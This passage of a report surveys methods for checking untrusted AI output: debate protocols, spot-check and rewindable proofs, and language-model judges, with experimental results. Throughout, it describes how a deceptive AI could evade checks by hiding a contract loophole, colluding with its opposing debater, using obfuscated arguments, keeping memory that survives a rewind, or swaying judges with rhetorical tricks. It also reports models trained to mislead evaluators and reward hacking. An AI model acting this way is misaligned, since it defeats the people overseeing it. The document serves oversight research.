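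The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. In its view, people are oracles for practical purposes, because we can ask them questions but can't write their judgment down as a formula. The team calls this requirement a heuristic. It doesn't apply where a program can verify the answer, as with greatest common divisors.

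The contract is hard to check quickly with a single prover. If one of its 400 clauses contains a loophole, a lawyer who reads 20 random clauses will miss it 95% of the time, and the AI that wrote the contract has no reason to point it out. A second AI that wins the debate by exposing flaws in the first AI's work has an incentive to show the lawyer that clause.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

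*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to compete in zero-sum debates. Two AIs see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge, the verifier, then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob disputes this, so Alice must split the range in two and give a count for each half. The counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice must split that half the same way.

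| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 75–87 | 3 | 2 |
| 75–81 | 2 | 1 |
| 75–78 | 1 | 0 |
| 77–78 | 1 | 0 |
| 77 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks a few additions and the claim that 77 is prime, which is false because 77 = 7 × 11. Forty splits are enough to settle a count of the primes up to a trillion. The same procedure could settle how many of a million documents are defamatory, and the judge would read only one document, after 20 splits. No step requires a polynomial, so the last step can rest on human judgment.

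Ordinary questions don't divide so neatly, but a debate can still follow a single line of argument. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so the debate should end only when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

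To see why debate reaches PSPACE, let H be the judge's procedure, which runs in polynomial time, and let q be the question. Alice can force a win if

$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2\cdots\; H(q,x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots)=1,$$

that is, if she has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on until the judge decides for her. With a single statement by Alice, this is NP. With a polynomial number of alternating statements, it covers every problem in PSPACE. For example, the debaters can settle who wins from a position in Hex by playing the game out. H only ever has to judge statements that the debaters actually made, so it can consult a lawyer, and the result relativizes.

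### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob needs the true counts to know which half of a range is wrong, and computing them may take exponential work. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited power.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole computation, including her prediction of every answer the lawyer would give. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge settles the dispute by checking that step, which takes at most one question to the lawyer, whether the contract has 400 clauses or 40,000. If Alice's conclusion about the contract is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by going through them all. If every step is right, he has no error to point to.

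*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits of the transcript the judge has to read. For a computation with a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the gate Bob disputes, and three give that gate's output and two inputs. For every problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

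Debate requires more human judgments if good lawyers disagree. Alice then has to predict the probability that a lawyer would approve each clause, and the debaters settle each answer by jointly drawing a random number that neither controls. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it by asking many lawyers. The number of opinions needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the result is to these probabilities. If no probability changes by more than ε, the chance of a final "yes" changes by at most Kε. The number of opinions doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but with the constants printed in the 2023 paper, it is about 20 million even for K = 1.

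The contract is a particularly bad case. If every clause's chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.99%, the contract's chance falls by about 4 percentage points, so K is close to 400. Asking several lawyers about every clause would be much cheaper.

### What the guarantees assume

At least one debater must argue for the truth. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same untrusted model and both aim to preserve the loophole, Bob can stay silent, and the judge can't distinguish this from honest agreement. Training each debater to beat the other is meant to prevent this collusion. Chen and colleagues instead study protocols that need no truthful prover. Silence is especially dangerous after training because, in the 2023 design, no person judges the debates at that stage and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

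The debaters also need comparable abilities, because Bob can't expose a loophole that only Alice understands. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob must also predict the lawyer's opinions accurately.

Finally, a lie must be harder to sustain than to refute. This is Irving and colleagues' central claim, but they say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Doubly-efficient debate proves a version of this claim for computations that Alice can write out in steps a person could judge.

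### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step may be impractical, because an AI can use shortcuts that no person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) considers a debate in which a debater expands only the disputed step. Suppose Alice needs 1,000 steps, and she could expand each into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. A full transcript would have a million steps, but if she expands only the step Bob disputes, she writes 2,000.

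But Bob now has to choose a step before anyone has expanded it, and he may not know which step is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a 2000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know that she is lying, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. If Bob picks one at random, nine times out of ten Alice will be defending a true claim, and she will win. The lie takes Alice almost no effort, but to refute it reliably, Bob would have to narrow down the factor, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

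This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can locate it. The judge can't reject an argument just because Bob says it has a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that such arguments arose naturally when people debated physics problems in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

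### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper proposes a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment settles what is true. Leaving aside the scaling between rounds, Alice's reward is

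$$a\,(z-p),$$

where p is Bob's probability, z is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it is false, and a is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high".

In the example with ten ranges, Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one claim and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. To profit from the lie, she would need to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

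If Alice is honest and knows the answers to her subclaims, she can gain from Bob's errors. Bob may stay consistent with a false estimate for several rounds, but eventually a human judges his claims. The stakes rise each round, so Alice gains more when Bob is caught than she lost in earlier rounds.

For this to work, her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. Errors in two of the eight are enough to overturn this. If there are always two such errors, in studies chosen at random each time, each of the eight is wrong a quarter of the time but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ = 4. The argument about the contract is much less stable.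 One bad clause is enough to make its conclusion wrong, so ρ = 400. Any long proof in which every step must be right has the same problem.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, she may lose even when she is right. This makes the protocol less complete, but it remains sound because Bob can still keep her from gaining by lying. The guarantee concerns average rewards, so it implies that well-trained debaters will usually answer correctly, but it does not let the judge tell whether a particular answer is right.

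Bob's strategy also takes much more computation than "comparable effort" might suggest. If Alice makes q subclaims at a time, the proven bound on his work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about 69 billion for 12 studies. The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which a corrected version fixed in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability.

The paper leaves open whether stability is necessary and which practical questions have stable arguments. It suggests requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. The paper also calls for protocols that can cope with systematic human errors and stop debaters from hiding information in their subclaims. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, adds that most real computations will have at least one unstable step. It also includes the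 problem of how a judge can tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, which matters because twelve studies provide much less support if they all rely on the same faulty data.

### Experiments with human judges

Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judges couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that without such hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

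*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The study also tested language models as judges.

| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
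|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The 16-point gain for individuals is statistically significant, but it overstates how much they learned, because they started below chance and guessing at random would have raised them to 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for anyone who has to rely on a single verdict. Voting helped, but discussion among the judges after the debate did not. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they were little more than a quarter of the total. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change.

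A debater can also persuade a judge without better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. Together, these tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick. The researchers had kept only versions of these debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. However, training an AI to win debates would also favour tactics that sway judges.

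### When a critic helps a model judge

In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three where it helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of only summarising them. These two differences plausibly explain why debate helped, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A verifier can test for both conditions beforehand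 on problems with known answers. A single critique was enough, since later rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward and the true answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then fell much less. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

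The critic could also exploit the judge by writing at length. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether the solution was right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the researchers acknowledge that such limits also keep the critic from explaining complicated objections. None of these experiments was designed to test obfuscated arguments, where even a critic with unlimited space may be unable to say what is wrong.

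## Spot checks on one AI when answers rest on human judgment

Debate works only if one of the two AIs argues for the truth. A verifier who can't count on that can still question a single AI and ask a person to judge a few of its steps. Whether a few steps are enough depends on how many of the person's judgments would have to change before the answer changed.

### Why one AI can hide one bad clause

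Suppose clause 217 of the 400-clause contract contains a loophole. The AI can send the same messages an honest AI would send if the lawyer approved all 400 clauses, so the verifier can discover the lie only by asking the lawyer about clause 217. If the AI put the loophole in a random clause, a verifier who asks about q clauses finds it with probability at most q/400. To find it two-thirds of the time, the verifier has to ask about at least 267 clauses.

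*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for random oracles, whose answers to different questions are independent. For any t, there is a computation of about t steps that a verifier facing one prover cannot check by asking the oracle far fewer than t questions. More rounds of conversation don't help. Cryptography doesn't either, because the cheating AI only has to run the honest AI's program with a false answer inserted, which takes little extra computing.

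A real lawyer's opinions are more predictable than a random oracle's. A verifier who knew which clauses usually contain loopholes could check those first, but an AI that also knew this would put the loophole somewhere else.

### Answers that survive a few wrong judgments

Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility result by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the AI keeps a record of every judgment, and its output really does follow from that record. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded judgments must be wrong, so

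$$\Pr[k \text{ random checks all pass}] \le (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

With ε = 5%, ninety checks bring this below 1%, whether the record contains a thousand judgments or a billion.

A survey average changes little when a few of the ratings behind it are wrong. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to rate 100,000 patient comments from 1 to 5, as a trained reader would, and to report the average. One wrong rating changes the total by at most 4, so the average can be off by more than 0.2 only if more than 5% of the ratings are wrong. In that case, ninety random checks would find no errors less than 1% of the time. Confirming the average to within 0.01 takes more checks, about 1,840. If the hospital only wants to know whether the average is above 4, a few wrong ratings could change the answer when the true average is close to 4, and the hospital doesn't know in advance whether it is.

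The contract is not robust, because a single bad clause changes the verdict. A lawyer would have to read 396 of the 400 clauses to have a 99% chance of finding it.

Chen and colleagues open with the example of a long contract. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by taking the majority answer from several people. For the contract, this makes the AI's lie slightly harder to catch with a spot check. If three lawyers judge each clause, the AI can hide the loophole by falsifying two of the 1,200 judgments, or one in 600, compared with one in 400 when one lawyer judges each clause. The extra lawyers protect the company against one lawyer's mistake, but the AI can still concentrate its lies on one clause.

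The paper also argues that an output isn't very meaningful if it depends on a few human answers, since people make mistakes. That is reasonable for a survey, but in a 400-clause contract, one loophole can ruin a company however good the other clauses are.

### Recording and sampling the judgments

If the hospital only needed an average, it could rate a sample of comments itself, without the AI's record. A protocol becomes useful when the computation processes the judgments further, or when some judgments determine the next questions.

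The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols relies on a succinct cryptographic argument. The AI runs the whole computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of this record. It then proves that it has a record matching the fingerprint and that the computation, given the recorded answers, would ask exactly the recorded questions and produce the claimed output. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, the AI reveals them, and the verifier asks the oracle the same questions.

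The proof shows that the output follows from the record, and the sample shows that most of the record is true. With ε = 5%, the verifier samples 40 entries. A record with more than 5% false answers still passes up to about 13% of the time, so a cautious verifier would sample more. The fingerprint prevents the AI from changing its record only if the AI can't break the hash function.

Two other protocols are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. They use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record and rejects if the record is far from every record that would justify the output. The AI supplies these entries on request, so the verifier must also check that the AI is answering the right questions. If the questions don't depend on earlier answers, the AI can use a protocol such as GKR to prove that it derived the questions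 correctly from the input.

Checking is harder when the questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the hospital's reader first decides whether a comment reports an injury and, only if it does, how serious the injury was. To check that the AI asked the second question about the right comments, the verifier needs the answers to the first, most of which it hasn't read. Another proof of proximity shows only that some record close to the true one would lead to these second questions. There may be many such records, and the AI could switch between them depending on which entries the verifier requests.

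Chen and colleagues therefore have the AI send a checksum for each level of questions at the start. The checksums are long enough that no two records close to the true one share one, so the AI can't switch between them later. The verifier then works backwards from the last level to the first. With d levels, it asks the person about d/ε questions instead of about 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its computing time still grows with the size of the survey, because it includes a term proportional to ε times the number of judgments in the record.

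### When the oracle is a polynomial

Chen and colleagues also consider oracles whose answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. The computation then doesn't have to be robust, and the verifier needs to query the oracle only once.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the computation asks it about 3 and 5. The AI encodes the questions in the polynomial G(z) = 2z + 1, which gives G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5. It encodes the answers in

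$$F(z) = G(z)^2 = 4z^2 + 4z + 1,$$

which gives 9 and 25. If the AI wants to claim that the second answer is 26, it needs a different polynomial, such as 4z² + 5z. The verifier makes the AI commit to both polynomials and then picks a random point, say 10. The AI has to reveal G(10) = 21 and 4·10² + 5·10 = 46 (modulo 101). The verifier asks the oracle about 21, receives 37 and rejects.

The lie goes undetected with probability at most 2/101, by the same root-counting argument as in sum-check. For S questions, an oracle of degree d and a field F, the probability is at most S·d/|F|, which is negligible when the field is large enough. One false answer among a billion changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so the verifier doesn't have to find the false answer itself. The protocol also relies on cryptography to stop the AI from changing its polynomials later.

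Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but a trusted party must then evaluate the polynomial at points that correspond to no entry, which generally requires processing the whole database. The method fails when the trusted party is a lawyer, for the same reason that sum-check does. The paper presents the method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

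### Rewinding the AI

Guan and colleagues found a way to hold the AI to its record without hashing. Their rewindable proofs work because whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later.

The AI first computes a record of the oracle's answers and every intermediate step of the computation. It encodes this record so that the encodings of any two different records would differ in many places, but doesn't send the result. The verifier saves the AI's state, then asks for entries one at a time, restoring the saved state before each new question. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the replies to all possible questions form a fixed string, as if the AI had written it down beforehand.

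The verifier uses such queries to check that the record leads to the claimed output, then samples some of the recorded judgments and asks the oracle the same questions. With ε = 5%, one run samples 36 judgments and accepts a wrong output with probability at most 1/3, and further runs reduce this probability. Because the AI fixes the whole record at once, the number of judgments needed doesn't grow with the number of levels, unlike in the protocol with checksums. The proof needs no cryptographic assumptions. The AI also avoids the work of hashing. In a test on an ordinary computation without an oracle, the rewindable version produced its proof about twice as fast as a leading cryptographic system.

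The experiment that replaced human judgment with an image classifier used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier saw only six pixels of an image at a time and named the right digit for 59.4% of random selections. The computation ran the classifier on many selections from the same image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. Guan and colleagues used 50 images for which the vote was at least 1/8-robust at the smallest size. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size.

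To keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below $2^{-40}$, the verifier sampled the smallest number k of verdicts for which $(1-\varepsilon)^k \le 2^{-41}$. With a robustness of ε = 0.31, k is 77. This number doesn't depend on the size of the vote, so the verifier needed about 76 verdicts whether the vote had $2^8$ or $2^{26}$. With ε = 0.05, it would have needed 555.

Verification took less time than recounting the vote once there were about seven million verdicts. This comparison favours recounting, because the researchers had computed all the verdicts in advance and either method could look them up. If each verdict took a person a minute, 80 verdicts would take 80 minutes and 67 million more than a century, so verification would be faster even for far smaller votes. But the researchers selected the images for robustness, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks have that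 robustness.

### What the verifier has to know and control

All of these protocols require the verifier to have a description of the computation that says which questions to ask the person and how to combine the answers. The hospital can write this description in a few lines, but the council that wants to know whether to charge drivers can't, because it doesn't know which judgments would settle the question. If the AI proposes the questions, someone must check that it hasn't left out an important one. Chen and colleagues list tasks without such a description as an open problem.

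In the theorems, an honest prover can also put every question to the oracle. If the oracle is a busy person, the AI has to predict most of the answers, and it will sometimes be wrong. An AI that predicts the hospital's reader correctly 99% of the time would pass ninety checks only about 40% of the time, even though its average would be accurate enough. The hospital could instead make 400 checks and accept up to nine mismatches. This AI would then pass about 99% of the time, while a record with more than 5% false ratings would pass less than 1% of the time. This requires more than four times as many human judgments.

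Rewinding also requires that the AI keep no memory outside the state that the verifier restores. If it can write to a file that survives the rewind, or send a message to another copy of itself, it can find out which entries it has already revealed and invent the rest to match. Guan and colleagues state that soundness fails in this case. The saved state must also include the source of the AI's random choices. An AI agent with web access would be hard to rewind completely, since websites may keep traces of its visits. A customer who uses a model over the internet must rely on the company that runs it to do the rewinding. Restoring a large model also means copying its state before every query, extra work that the experiment did not count.

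### Signed judgments and confidential data

Asking a person to check an answer can reveal confidential information. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights. An AI draws the conclusion from medical records that the employer shouldn't see, and checking it takes a physician's judgment about those records. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the employer that the conclusion is correct and reveal nothing else. They prove that some computations with an oracle have no such proof, even if the verifier can take as long as the computation itself or listen to a debate. To check an answer, the verifier has to ask the oracle the question, which may contain the confidential information.

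The physician can remove this obstacle by digitally signing each answer together with its question. The AI can then prove that it holds a record of validly signed answers that leads to its conclusion, without revealing the record. The verifier doesn't have to consult the physician, so the method needs neither a robust computation nor an honest opponent. However, it relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and the physician must sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret.

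This would work even for the contract. The AI could quickly prove to the company that a lawyer had signed an approval of every clause, but the lawyer would first have to read all 400.

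## Using a language model as the verifier

The council considering a charge on drivers can't ask for a certificate and has no list of judgments to sample. It can still give the AI's twenty pages to a second language model and ask whether the recommendation is right. A model judge is fast, costs little to run and can assess any text, but no theorem limits how often it accepts a wrong answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting answers with an approximate judge raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct one. The value of a verdict depends on the judge's error rates and on what share of the answers it judges are right.

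### How to measure the gap in models

Researchers usually measure the generation-verification gap in language models by comparing accuracies. *When Does Verification Pay Off* uses a figure called verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = \Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{judge accepts}] - \Pr[\text{right}]$$

The gain from a judge is the accuracy a user gets by asking again until the judge accepts an answer, minus the accuracy without a judge. In a study of 37 models and nine benchmarks, models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in a different model family. Gains were larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on others. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

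Multiple-choice questions can distort the comparison. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a benchmark with two options per question, because right and wrong options differ in style. A model that seems good at recognising right answers may be relying partly on these differences.

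### Where the gap is large, small or reversed

Models often recognise facts they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models could confirm the right cure before they could name it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure before they lost the ability to confirm it.

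The same gap appears in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two fans disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong score 2% of the time, and both or neither otherwise. The gap depends on how much has been written about a subject. It is small for obscure facts, which models can neither recall nor recognise, and for well-known facts, which they recall and recognise well.

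A language model verifier can accept outdated facts. When the researchers replaced the invented cure with a new one, the models named the new cure but accepted both the old one and the new one. An untrusted AI could exploit this by citing figures that used to be true.

How well a language model checks hard mathematics depends on the model. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in leading models' solutions to recent competition problems. The benchmark scores a judge by averaging the share of right steps it accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% and GPT-4.1 only 56.2%. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of right steps and 86% of wrong ones. The weak judges failed by approving nearly everything, which is a useful warning even though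 newer models probably do better.

Pandit and colleagues also had three models grade their own solutions. The models usually graded a larger share of steps accurately than they had solved correctly, which the researchers take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But the solver's score is a low bar, because a judge that accepts every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are right and so matches that score without checking anything.

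A model can also be worse at checking answers than at solving the problems itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model that could solve 93% of a set of school mathematics problems. When it judged finished answers without an answer key, it accepted 65% of the wrong ones. Telling it to recompute the answer helped little. But when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one given, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even when they came from a model trained to get past it.

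If a judge first solves the problem itself and then accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the solver. It also rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong, though in this experiment it accepted 97% of right answers. Because the judge has to solve the problem, checking is no easier than solving. In a test on code, the method helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of that judge's own programs were wrong. Answers must also be short enough to compare, since two models could write very different reports about the council's charge and both be right.

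### Judging without being able to solve

In principle, a model can learn to judge answers that it could never find. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove this for a judge that scores an answer y to a question x by how much training has changed its probability:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

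Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model after training, and β is a constant. The judge can score every right answer at least δ above every wrong one even if training makes right answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely. If this factor is 10 and the original model would have produced a right answer once in $10^{30}$ attempts, the trained model might still need $10^{29}$ attempts to produce one, even though it ranks answers perfectly.

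The researchers tested this on the task of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Their model ranked a valid trip above an invalid one in 99.3% of new cases, but it never produced a valid trip itself. The test pairs came from a fixed dataset, not from a prover searching for trips that would fool the model. A short program could have checked these trips perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show that training would work as well where no such program exists.

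### When most accepted answers are wrong

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 candidate answers to difficult questions, and 1% of them are right. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones will accept 95 right answers and 495 wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 1% of the candidates to 16% of the accepted answers, a verifier gain of 15 percentage points, but most of the accepted answers are still wrong.

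A second judge with the same error rates can help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes.

| Judges that must accept | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two with independent errors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two, where the second also accepts half of the first's wrong answers | 90 | 248 | 27% |
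| Two with identical errors | 95 | 495 | 16% |

If 1% of answers are right, the odds that a given answer is right start at 1 to 99. When a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones accepts the answer, those odds are multiplied by 95/5, or 19. The odds are therefore 19 to 99 after one judge accepts the answer, and 361 to 99 after a second, independent judge also accepts it.

Generating more candidates doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. A user who keeps asking until one judge accepts will need about 17 attempts on average, and the accepted answer will still be right 16% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limit holds however much computing power the user has. They also find that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrong answers are harmful. If the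 AI can't answer a question at all, more attempts only raise the chance that a wrong answer will be accepted.

Zhou measured this on programming problems by using the judge to choose one of 16 candidate programs. The judge approved about 88% of the chosen programs, compared with 47% when there was only one candidate. The share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

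Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing judges with more accurate ones may make their errors less independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the agreement on wrong options was 87%, and a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

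Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the right answer. The models' correlation was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

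An average correlation can also hide how often every model gets the same question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, shows that no way of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on these questions, and that pairwise correlations underestimated how common they were by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A verifier should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, such as a program's output or a source that a person can look up, rather than a second opinion from a similar model.

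### Models that revise their own answers

A model is the judge most likely to share its own mistakes. In early work on self-correction, researchers asked models to review their answers and try again. According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and Ryo Kamoi and colleagues confirmed this in 2024. Sometimes the models replaced right answers with wrong ones. Asking "are you sure?" gives a model no new information, and the 2026 study found that revision mostly amounted to generating another answer.

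Current reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off* searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. This may explain why a further round of self-checking adds little. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training models on more examples of a solver noticing and correcting a mistake did not make them more likely to correct a wrong answer. *FoE* (2026) found that 67% of models' attempts to correct a mistake before their first complete solution were genuine, but false corrections and refusals to correct became more common in later solutions.

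Better prompts may fix some of these failures. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), explicit instructions to reflect more thoroughly fixed 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had failed. But the researchers knew that these answers were wrong. A user who doesn't know which answers are wrong would also need to know how many right answers the same instructions would make wrong.

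Outside feedback helps because it adds information. *AhaPro* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gladys Tyen and colleagues that models correct their reasoning better when someone tells them where the error is. A failed test or an error message from a proof checker can also show where the error is. The user can then rely on the test or proof checker, rather than the model's opinion, to decide whether the revised answer is right.

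### Training a model against an imperfect judge

Developers often train a language model to get high ratings from people, or from a reward model that imitates people's ratings. The language model may then learn to produce wrong answers that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 45 evaluators, who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a program. The training rewards came from automatic substitutes for human approval.

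| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. Models that the researchers trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less often.

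These figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but the table is weak evidence of how much ordinary training rewards this.

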